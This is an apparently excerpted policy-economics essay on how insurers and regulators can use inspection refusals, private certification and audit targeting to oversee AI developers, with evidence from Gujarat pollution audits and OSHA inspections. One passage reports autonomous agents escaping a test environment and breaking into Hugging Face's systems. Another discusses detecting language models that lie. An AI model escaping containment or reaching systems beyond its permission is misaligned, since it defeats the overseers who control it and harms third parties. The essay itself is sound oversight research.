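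Outside the ideal case, a refusal is evidence that a developer is high-risk, but not proof. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are high-risk, and that 80% of these decline inspection, compared with 20% of the others. Then 24 high-risk developers and 14 others decline, so a developer that declines has a 24 in 38 chance of being high-risk, or about 63%, up from 30%. Among the 62 that accept, only 6 are high-risk, or about 10%.

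This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Write h for the share of developers that are high-risk, a for the fraction of those that decline, and b for the fraction of the others that decline. The probability that a developer that declines is high-risk is

h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·b)

| Case | High-risk share (h) | High-risk developers that decline (a) | Others that decline (b) | Chance that a refuser is high-risk |
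|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Others nearly always accept | 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Others often have reasons to decline | 30% | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Few developers are high-risk | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Safer developers decline more often | 30% | 20% | 40% | 18% |

For a given share of high-risk developers, the probability that a developer who refuses inspection is high-risk depends only on the ratio of a to b. If 8% of high-risk developers and 2% of the others declined, that probability would still be 63%, but refusals would be so rare that insurers would learn almost nothing from an acceptance. Kunreuther's claim that firms declining inspection are more likely to be high-risk holds whenever a is larger than b. How much more likely they are depends on b, the share of safer firms that refuse.

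The difference affects prices. If the fair premium is $5 million for a safer developer and $20 million for a high-risk one, an insurer that knew nothing about a developer would charge $9.5 million. A refusal would justify about $14.5 million in the starting case, but only about $10.5 million if 60% of the safer developers also declined. Even in the starting case, only 63% of the developers that decline are high-risk, so a refusal is a good reason for a regulator to look more closely but a weak one for punishment.

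### Innocent reasons to decline

An inspector who sees how a developer trains its models might pass that knowledge to a rival, even by accident. Companies in many industries guard such information. Smith cites research showing that firms often redact contracts they must file with American securities regulators, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates on calls with investors. The best developers may have the most to protect. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, which Smith also describes, good news about a company can lead an outsider to harm it. In some of the model's outcomes, only companies with moderate results disclose them, so the best companies stay silent along with the worst.

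Every outsider with deep access also gives thieves another possible route to the model weights, so a developer that guards its weights well may refuse a request that a careless one would grant. Refusing to hand over a copy of the weights is therefore weak evidence of danger, but refusing to let an inspector run supervised tests on the developer's own machines is stronger evidence.

Legal exposure is a less innocent reason to refuse inspection, because a developer with more to hide has more to fear from a written report. But safer developers have some reason to fear it too. Collins and colleagues say that most insurance customers turn out to have safety problems that need fixing, so even a good company can expect an inspector to write down something a plaintiff could use. They also thought that without support from industry trade groups, lawsuits would probably cause their programme to fail.

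The threat of a lawsuit can also make silence reassuring. *No News Is Good News* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk being sued if they hide bad news. When investors expect companies to reveal bad news, they value silent companies more highly. If courts heavily punished AI developers for hiding serious incidents, a developer that reported none would look safer, but refusing inspection would still make it look bad.

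Cost alone can explain why a small company refuses an inspection. Suppose that small developers' fair premiums range from $100,000 to $500,000. Proving itself safe would save a developer at most $400,000, so none would pay $1 million for an inspection, and an insurer couldn't tell from their refusals which ones are dangerous. Insurers should therefore compare developers of similar size.

A developer may also refuse inspection because it thinks the standard is wrong. It might control a danger by a method the standard doesn't recognise, or believe that the required tests measure the wrong thing. A developer that expects to fail can give the same reasons, so a developer's behaviour is better evidence than its explanation. An objection is more believable if the developer raised it before knowing how it would score, or accepts inspection against another demanding standard.

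Developers with strong reputations may avoid a certificate because wanting one looks bad. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when an audience has its own information about people's quality, among those with the same good news, the weakest gain the most by announcing it. They test the idea on academics' use of "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A leading AI developer might likewise leave a basic safety certificate to lesser-known rivals. This explanation applies only to easy standards, because a certificate that mediocre developers can't earn doesn't make its holder look weak.

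An insurer or regulator can check many of these explanations by changing the offer. Suppose that 60% of safer developers decline because they fear inspection would expose their model weights, so a refusal implies only a 36% chance of high risk. The inspector then offers to work in a secure room on the developer's premises, and only 10% of safer developers decline. If 80% of high-risk developers still decline, a refusal now implies a 77% chance of high risk. Insurers or regulators could similarly test other explanations with a subsidised fee for small firms or a legal rule that keeps reports out of court, although such a rule would also deprive victims of evidence.

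### Partial refusals

A developer can accept an inspection and still keep the inspector away from its worst problems. Milgrom analysed a case in which a seller has many pieces of information but the buyer can absorb only a few. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable piece shown.

Suppose an inspector could score ten parts of a developer's safety work from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If the developer knows the scores and opens only its three best parts to inspection, those three will average about 82, although all ten average 50. The lowest of the three will typically score about 73, and the seven hidden parts score no higher than that, so a reader should expect them to average about 36. If the inspector picked three parts at random, their expected average would be 50, the same as for all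 ten.

Readers can make this correction only if they know how much the inspector didn't see and who chose the scope. Unlike a redaction, a narrow scope may leave no visible gap. For example, a developer might submit every model it sells and never mention a more capable one that it uses only internally. Milgrom's main result assumes that buyers can detect such omissions. An audit report comes closer to meeting that condition if the auditor lists what they asked for and what the developer withheld, and says whether the missing material could change the conclusion.

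### Hidden failures

In the chemical-plant scheme, inspection reports would reach the regulator only through the company, so the regulator could not tell a failed inspection from a refused one.

Of 1,000 developers with the starting rates above, 380 decline inspection and 620 accept. If inspectors wrongly pass 20% of high-risk developers and wrongly fail 10% of the others, 516 developers pass and 104 fail. If those that fail withhold their reports, the regulator sees 484 silent developers, about 60% of them high-risk. Among developers that fail, 46% are high-risk, compared with 63% of those that decline, because so few high-risk developers accept inspection. Mixing the two groups therefore barely changes the regulator's estimate of the risk among silent developers, but it hides the 104 in which inspectors have just found, or believe they have found, specific faults.

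If developers can hide failed inspections, they can also keep trying until they pass. If a high-risk developer has a 20% chance of passing each inspection and the inspectors' errors are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. It can then submit the passing report and say nothing about the others. A public register of every inspection that starts would prevent this, even if it left out the findings, but some developers would no longer volunteer for inspection.

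### When inspection is compulsory

If the law requires every developer to accept inspection, only the results can show which developers are safer, because agreeing to be inspected no longer does. If reports showed only whether a developer had passed an easy standard, nearly all developers would look alike, so a mandate that replaces a voluntary scheme needs graded or detailed reports to preserve the same information.

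Refusing a mandatory inspection, however, can reveal more about a developer's risk than declining a voluntary one. Suppose that penalties cut refusals to 10% of high-risk developers and 1% of the others. Of 1,000 developers, 300 of them high-risk, 37 would refuse, and 30 of those (about 81%) would be high-risk. The penalty has to be large, because a rich developer could simply pay a small fine to avoid inspection. A developer might also refuse to challenge the law in court, and that refusal would be weaker evidence of high risk.

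Compulsory disclosure can also discourage companies from investigating their own risks, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its fair premium is $2 million or $10 million, with equal odds, and could find out by spending $1 million on tests. When disclosure is voluntary, it can reveal a good result and hide a bad one. Every developer therefore tests, and insurers assume that any developer that discloses nothing got a bad result and charge it $10 million. When the law requires developers to disclose whatever they know, insurers assume that a developer that discloses nothing hasn't tested, and charge it the average of $6 million. Testing would lead to the same average premium and cost $1 million more, so nobody tests.

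Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure is better for information companies already have, but a duty merely to hand over existing results can discourage companies from testing. A duty to undergo inspection can avoid this problem if the auditor runs the tests or the standard requires the developer to run them. Grossman saw a different danger in very broad disclosure laws, which is that sellers who fear lawsuits release so much material, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer tell from it which sellers are good. Similarly, an auditor given 100,000 pages may miss the ten that matter, even though the developer has refused nothing.

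## Theory: how certification helps a regulator choose whom to audit

Once some firms have accepted outside inspection and others have declined it, a regulator still has to decide where to send its own auditors. Suppose it oversees 100 firms and can audit 10 a year. If it chooses at random, each firm faces a 10% chance of an audit.

Now suppose that 60 of the firms hold a certificate from a private inspector, and the regulator re-inspects 5% of those each year. That takes 3 audits and leaves 7 for the other 40 firms, which each face a 17.5% chance. If 80 firms have certificates, re-inspection takes 4 audits, and the remaining 20 firms face a 30% chance. Write N for the number of firms, C for those with certificates, A for the regulator's yearly audits and r for the re-inspection rate. An uncertified firm's chance of an audit, q, is

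q = (A − r·C) / (N − C)

This chance rises with C only if r is below A/N, the rate at which the regulator would visit firms if it treated them all alike. If this regulator re-inspected 10% of certified firms, uncertified firms would also face a 10% chance of an audit, however many firms were certified. Orszag (2003), in *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that high-risk firms are more likely to face a government audit as more firms choose private inspection, but this is true only if the regulator re-inspects certified firms at a rate below A/N.

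Suppose that 30 of the 100 firms are high-risk and that 24 of those are among the 40 without certificates. Ten random audits a year would reach 3 high-risk firms on average. With certification, 7 audits of uncertified firms would reach about 4.2 and 3 re-inspections of certified firms another 0.3, for a total of 4.5. That is 50% more with the same staff, but more than 25 high-risk firms would still go unvisited. Identifying high-risk sites doesn't help much if the regulator has too few people to inspect them. The EPA had neither inspected nor audited 296 of the 493 chemical facilities that its own emergency office had identified as high-risk (EPA 2009).

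### Why certification spreads or stalls

A firm that falls short of the standard seeks a certificate when

D + q·F > K

Here D is the firm's saving on its insurance premium, F is the penalty it would pay if the regulator audited it, and K is the cost of getting certified, including any repairs needed to pass. A firm that already meets the standard would face no penalty, so its decision depends mostly on the premium saving.

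Suppose that none of the 100 firms meets the standard yet, the premium saving is $1 million and the penalty is $10 million. Certification costs $1.9 million at 40 of the firms, $2.1 million at another 20, $2.5 million at 20 more and $5 million at the last 20.

| Firms already certified | Chance of an audit without a certificate | Gain from certification | Cost to the next group |
|---|---|---|---|
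| 0 | 10% | $2.0m | $1.9m (40 firms) |
| 40 | 13.3% | $2.33m | $2.1m (20 firms) |
| 60 | 17.5% | $2.75m | $2.5m (20 firms) |
| 80 | 30% | $4.0m | $5.0m (20 firms) |

At the original odds of an audit, only the first 40 firms would have applied. Once they are certified, the regulator can shift audits to the remaining firms, which raises their odds enough that 20 more apply, and then another 20. The process stops at 80 because, for the firms that are left, even a 30% chance of an audit doesn't justify spending $5 million. Collins and colleagues hoped for this kind of "virtuous cycle" at chemical plants.

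If the premium saving were $800,000, the same process would never start. The first 40 firms would each gain $1.8 million from a certificate that costs $1.9 million, so none would apply and the odds would stay at 10%. But if 80 firms already had certificates, each would gain $3.8 million from keeping its own, so none would give it up. Both outcomes are stable. Moving the industry from the first to the second would take 17 certified firms, so a regulator could start the process by paying 17 firms a little over $100,000 each for one year.

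Small penalties can also stop it. If the fine is only $2,300, as West Fertilizer's was, raising the chance of an audit from 1.5% to 4% a year raises the expected annual penalty from about $35 to $92. Nobody would pay for an inspection to avoid that. Unless the EPA had imposed much larger fines, the chemical-plant scheme would have depended almost entirely on insurers' discounts.

### Sorting firms by their record

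A regulator can also divide firms by their past behavior. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, used this idea to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In the model, the regulator puts firms into two groups, and inspects the second more often and fines it more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, where it has a chance of moving back if an inspection finds it complying.

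In an example from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), compliance costs a firm 200 in each period. Firms in the light group face a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while firms in the heavy group face a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Even in the heavy group, the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would break the rules rather than spend 200 to comply.

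A firm that looks further ahead may comply. Suppose an inspected, compliant firm has a 90% chance of leaving the heavy group, and the firm values each period at 90% of the one before. If it never complies, it stays in the heavy group forever and its expected fines total 1,500. If it complies whenever it is in the heavy group, its total expected cost is about 880, because it soon returns to the light group, where the expected fine is 10. Harrington called this effect leverage.

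The same firm breaks the rules whenever it is in the light group, which is about 69% of the time. Firms with lower costs always comply, firms with higher costs never do, and firms in between alternate. Leverage therefore achieves some compliance on a small budget. If the regulator instead spread the same number of inspections evenly, with a fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88 and this firm would never comply.

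Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who chose repeatedly whether to comply. In the heavy group, with a compliance cost of 200, the model predicted no violations when the chance of leaving after a good inspection was 90%, and constant violations when it was 10%. The students broke the rules 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. They responded to the incentive, but far less sharply than the model predicted.

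The theory itself also has critics. Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers another explanation for the high compliance, which is that an agency overlooks some violations in return for better behaviour elsewhere. Such a bargain seems plausible with a few large AI developers, since each would deal with the same officials on many matters.

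A certificate puts a firm in something like Harrington's light group, which is a reason for caution because that group is where the violations happen. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that moving firms between groups gives no advantage when the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the heavy group, so only the expected penalty in the light group counts. Friesen's scheme moves firms into the heavy group at random and releases them once an inspection finds them complying. It needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, but it leaves the light group uninspected, so firms there will break the rules.

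That may be acceptable for minor pollution, but if one lapse could cause a catastrophe, certified firms need a deterrent of their own. Suppose a certified firm could save $1 million a year by neglecting its safety work. With a 5% chance of re-inspection and a $10 million penalty, its expected loss would be only $500,000. Losing the certificate would have to cost the firm another $10 million to remove the financial incentive to neglect safety.

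### How often to re-inspect

A careless firm may also get a certificate without making any repairs, if the certifier is lenient or makes mistakes. Write k for the inspection fee and f for the false-pass rate, the chance that such a firm passes. A firm that passes gains the premium discount and exchanges the odds q for the lower odds r. One that fails has lost only the fee, since the regulator can't tell it from a firm that never applied. Applying is therefore not worth its while as long as

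r·F ≥ q·F + D − k/f

The lowest r that satisfies this condition is best for the regulator, because any further re-inspection takes audits away from uncertified firms. The table below assumes 60 certified firms, 10 audits, a $10 million penalty, a $1 million discount and a $500,000 fee.

| False-pass rate | Re-inspection rate needed | Audits spent on certified firms | Chance of an audit without a certificate |
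|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 25% | 6% | 3.6 | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 6 | 10% |
| 100% | 12% | 7.2 | 7% |

If certifiers pass half of all careless firms, certification saves the regulator no visits, because it has to visit certified firms as often as uncertified ones. If certifiers pass every applicant, the regulator should visit certified firms more often than uncertified ones, since careless firms have a strong reason to buy a certificate.

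The zero in the top row is misleading in practice, because a regulator that never re-inspects certified firms has no way to learn that its certifiers have become lenient. Even with 3 visits a year, it learns slowly. If a tenth of certified firms are careless, 3 random visits have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and five years of such visits have a 79% chance.

Larger penalties for certified firms can replace some of these visits. If a careless firm with a certificate had to pay $20 million when caught, the re-inspection rate needed at a 50% false-pass rate would fall from 10% to about 7%. Regulators often reduce fines instead for companies that have compliance programmes or report themselves. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that such discounts can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. For example, a 25% chance of a $10 million fine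 deters a violation worth $2 million, but halving the fine makes the violation profitable on average.

The regulator can also change how certifiers earn money. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies hire private regulators to show that they meet targets set by government. In the model, paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, because AI companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the private regulators are looking, which leaves those regulators with little reason to develop better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This too requires re-inspection, since otherwise nobody would discover the misses.

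### Untested risks and lost expertise

Even an honest certifier checks only what the standard covers. If a standard for AI developers tested how a chatbot answers users in distress but ignored theft of model weights, a developer short of staff might move engineers from security to the chatbot, making the company more dangerous but more likely to pass. Wharton Risk Center's *Third Party Inspections* describes a study that compared American chemical plants' records of everyday injuries with their records of serious chemical accidents. It found only weak evidence that good everyday safety helps to prevent major accidents. A certificate based on how well a site avoids frequent, minor failures could therefore make the regulator less likely to audit a site with a serious hidden danger.

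Firms' own reports are unlikely to reveal serious violations. The EPA reduces fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared these violations with those that ordinary enforcement detected and found that the disclosed ones were typically minor and more often involved reporting requirements.

The regulator's own skill may decline too. If private inspectors do most of the routine work, government auditors see fewer well-run firms to compare the bad ones with, and the best auditors may leave for private employers. Audits deter violations only if they are likely to find them. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching a given fault is then 32% in one audit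 and about 69% over three yearly audits.

With auditors like these, an uncertified firm that has a single fault and a 17.5% chance of an audit has only a 5.6% chance of being caught that year. Its expected penalty falls from $1.75 million to $560,000. In the earlier example with 100 firms, this drop would be enough to stop certification from starting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that regulators should improve detection and targeting instead of adding auditors. In its formula, however, checking 10 controls instead of 8 helps exactly as much as raising the detection rate from 80% to 100%. The argument for better detection is that automated checks are cheap to repeat.

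### When there are only a few developers

A regulator can visit every one of a handful of frontier developers each year, so it doesn't need a lottery to choose among them. Its expert time is limited, though. Suppose there are five developers and government experts have 10,000 hours a year, or 2,000 for each developer. If four developers get certified and the regulator spends 500 hours checking each of them, it has 8,000 hours left for the fifth, which puts intense pressure on that developer to get certified too. The formula for q still works, with hours in place of audits.

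But four companies that could each cause enormous harm now get a quarter as much attention as before. Sampling might make up for this with thousands of chemical plants, but it can't with so few developers. Re-inspecting 5% of five developers each year would mean one visit among them every four years, and a regulator could never estimate a certifier's false-pass rate from so few cases.

Extra hours are also of limited use without access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Many more hours under those terms might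 have added little.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and tested how far access to a model's inner workings, number of queries and auditor size could substitute for one another. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting a developer that had swapped in a false response. Access to one layer of the model's internal activity provided most of the benefit in detecting lies told by language models. The first two tests used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. The results still suggest that a regulator with limited access could compensate with more computing power in some audits, but probably not when it suspects deception.

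Audit findings also go out of date faster in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. Three annual audits may have a 69% chance of catching a persistent fault, but by the third year the developer will probably have replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. That would make a certificate more meaningful but more expensive, since a developer might have to renew it several times a year.

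### Probability times harm

The model with 100 firms treats every accident as equally bad, but AI developers differ too much in size for that assumption to hold. Suppose a careful, very large developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion in harm, while a careless small one has a 4% chance of causing $500 million. The careless developer is 40 times as likely to have an accident, but its expected harm is $20 million a year, against $200 million for the careful one. If a certificate showed that the large developer's true chance was only a quarter as high, its expected harm would still be $50 million a year. A certificate can lower a regulator's estimate of the probability of an accident, but it doesn't reduce the harm an accident would cause.

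The value of an audit also depends on how much danger it would remove:

value of an audit = probability × harm × share of the risk that the audit would remove

A careful developer may have few faults left to find. But if it is large, with $200 million in expected harm, an audit that removes a tenth of its risk prevents $20 million in harm. An audit that halves a careless developer's expected harm of $20 million prevents $10 million. If the two audits take the same time, the regulator should audit the large developer first, unless that audit would remove less than a twentieth of the developer's risk. Nobody can measure these shares precisely, but a regulator that sends its experts only to uncertified developers is in effect assuming that an audit would remove almost no risk at any certified one.

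### Where certification could save the most work

Certification could save a regulator far more time on smaller developers and deployers (companies that use AI systems built by others) than on frontier developers. Suppose there are 1,000 of these smaller companies and each audit takes 100 hours. Auditing them all would take 100,000 hours a year. If 800 were certified, the regulator could re-inspect 5% of those and audit the other 200 in 24,000 hours. Cutting each audit of the five frontier developers from 2,000 hours to 500 would save only 7,500 hours, and a fault missed at one of those companies could do the most harm.

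Smaller companies also come closer to meeting Er's conditions for outside inspection. Er's main example was ammonia refrigeration, where many small plants use the same well-understood equipment. Thousands of clinics use AI for the same narrow task of transcribing doctors' notes, so experts could write a fairly exact standard for it.

If each private inspection takes 100 hours, certifying 800 companies takes 80,000 hours. That brings the total to 104,000, slightly more than if the government had audited every company itself. The scheme therefore adds capacity only if certifiers can find competent people whom the government couldn't have hired. AI has no equivalent of the insurance inspectors in the chemical-plant proposal, and Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the field's most urgent problems.

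Their own proposal covers frontier developers but not companies that only deploy other people's models. They argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it relies on. If the 800 certified companies all used models from the same five developers, an undetected fault in one model could invalidate hundreds of certificates.

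## Experiments on auditors, inspections and silence

Whether certification saves a regulator any work depends largely on how often a lenient certifier passes a careless firm. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat allows a rough estimate of this from real audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories that had to undergo pollution audits. They changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor for about half of the factories and left the rest under the ordinary rules.

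### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, because the board's own inspections appeared to be failing. Each plant picks and pays a private auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

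The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

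The prices suggest that these safeguards didn't work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the ordinary rules paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, and factory owners went to court to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow up on them.

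To check what the plants were emitting, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The college staff found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low.

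### Four changes at once

At the other plants, the researchers and the board made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
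4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups, which shows how far each group's audit reports were from the actual levels.

| All pollutants, late in the second year | Ordinary rules | Reformed rules |
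|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Over-limit readings that auditors passed (estimate) | 65% | 14% |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For fine particles, auditors under the reformed rules still put 39% of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

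The last row is the gap divided by the share of readings that were really over the limit, so it would be higher if auditors also failed some clean readings. It describes single readings, and each plant had about seven, so it is only a loose guide to how many bad plants would get through. The difference is still large enough to matter to a regulator. In the earlier example of 100 firms, certifiers who passed 65% of careless applicants would force the regulator to visit certified firms more often than uncertified ones. If they passed 14%, the regulator could make nearly all its visits to uncertified firms, apart from those needed to keep the certifiers honest.

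The same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the reform didn't work by finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules, readings at plants under the reformed rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

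This experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few plants to test each one separately and the researchers thought some would fail alone. With higher pay but no back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money or hand it back to the client. If auditors were back-checked but not assigned to plants, a reputation for leniency would still win them business. An assigned auditor on a low fee would still have to cut corners.

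Two comparisons hint at the reforms' separate effects. Reported pollution under the reformed rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) just as accuracy pay began. Auditors whom the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the ordinary rules, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so a proposal that adopts only the central fund, for example, can't count on Gujarat's results.

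### Whether the factories got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed rules. Most of the improvement was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution can fall substantially with little effect on compliance when plants start far above the limit. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste uses up in a river, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, while the legal limit was 30. The standard deviation was 203, so a drop of 0.30 standard deviations would lower the average to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

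Nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because only they had much to fear from a truthful report. When the board's inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The estimate also depends partly on a few plants under the ordinary rules with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 0.5% or 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reasons not to cap these readings, since the plants had long records of violations and their other samples were bad too. They put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start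 colluding with the auditors they check.

The Gujarat study seems to have influenced policy. In *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped pay for the study, lists better audit rules in the state among the study's effects. 3ie says it looks for evidence that a study contributed to a change rather than proof that it caused the change.

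The results are strong evidence against the version of the chemical-plant proposal in which a plant picks a certified auditor from a list and pays the fee, because Gujarat's ordinary system is very similar. They are less relevant to the version that relies on insurers' own inspectors, because the experiment didn't involve insurers.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The same four economists began a second experiment with the board in August 2009. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes a sample of 960 plants, half of which got extra government inspections. The board had been visiting these plants a little over once a year on average. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre that supported the work, the new schedule was one inspection in the first quarter of each year and a 66% chance of another in each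 of the other three quarters. This added about three visits a year, and the board chose neither the plants nor the dates.

The treated plants got more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their total pollution barely changed. Some plants that would have been slightly over the limit moved to just below it. The board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal duties, but this had no significant effect either.

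The plants could have polluted less, because most already owned equipment that cut pollution sharply when they ran it. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that inspectors on the extra visits found many more plants over the limit, but no more with readings above five or ten times the limit. The board was already visiting the worst polluters often and punished only them, so an ordinary violator would escape punishment even if inspectors came every day.

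The design guards against a simpler explanation for the weak result, that officials went easier on plants in the experiment. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspection reports came from the extra visits, and the researchers found no significant difference in how those officials treated the two groups after similar findings. About 18% of plants dropped out before the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the rate was similar in both groups.

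In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) then used the experiment to model the board's choices. Left to itself, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is good evidence against taking all discretion away, although the figure comes from a model rather than a direct test of the two methods, and officials who choose their targets can also favour friends.

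The two Gujarat experiments are hard to reconcile completely. If the board already knew which plants polluted most, truthful audits shouldn't have worried those plants so much. Perhaps the board suspected them but lacked good measurements. Its inspectors made spot checks of about half an hour, while auditors came for a day at a time. The samples also differed, since about half of the 960 plants didn't have to be audited. The few extreme readings may also have exaggerated the effect of the audit reform.

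### Inspections and injuries in the United States

Random inspections have improved workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

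The compensation figure is especially relevant to insurers, because employers or their insurers pay workers' compensation for injuries. A 26% fall would allow a substantial premium discount. But an insurer's inspector can't issue fines as a government inspector can, so an insurer might not get the same result. Levine also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces.

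*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later examined a federal programme in which OSHA allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%, which implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace without an inspection. The programme focused on workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*.

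The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. At the average rate, 1,000 inspections prevent 2,400 serious injuries, so better targeting might have prevented as many as 4,800. This too is an estimate of what would have happened, since OSHA didn't try the new method. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, urge the agency to adopt it.

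OSHA could have prevented nearly as many injuries by simply inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries, without estimating how many each inspection would prevent. This is encouraging for regulators that can't measure the share of harm an audit would remove. But OSHA could forecast injuries only because it had data on many past ones.

### How people judge silence

Targeting by refusal needs a different kind of evidence, because it works only if insurers and regulators draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. If everyone reasoned as the unravelling argument assumes, senders would disclose nearly everything.

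Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this and kept quiet because of it. The more they withheld, the more favourably they expected receivers to treat silence, and their expectations were accurate on average.

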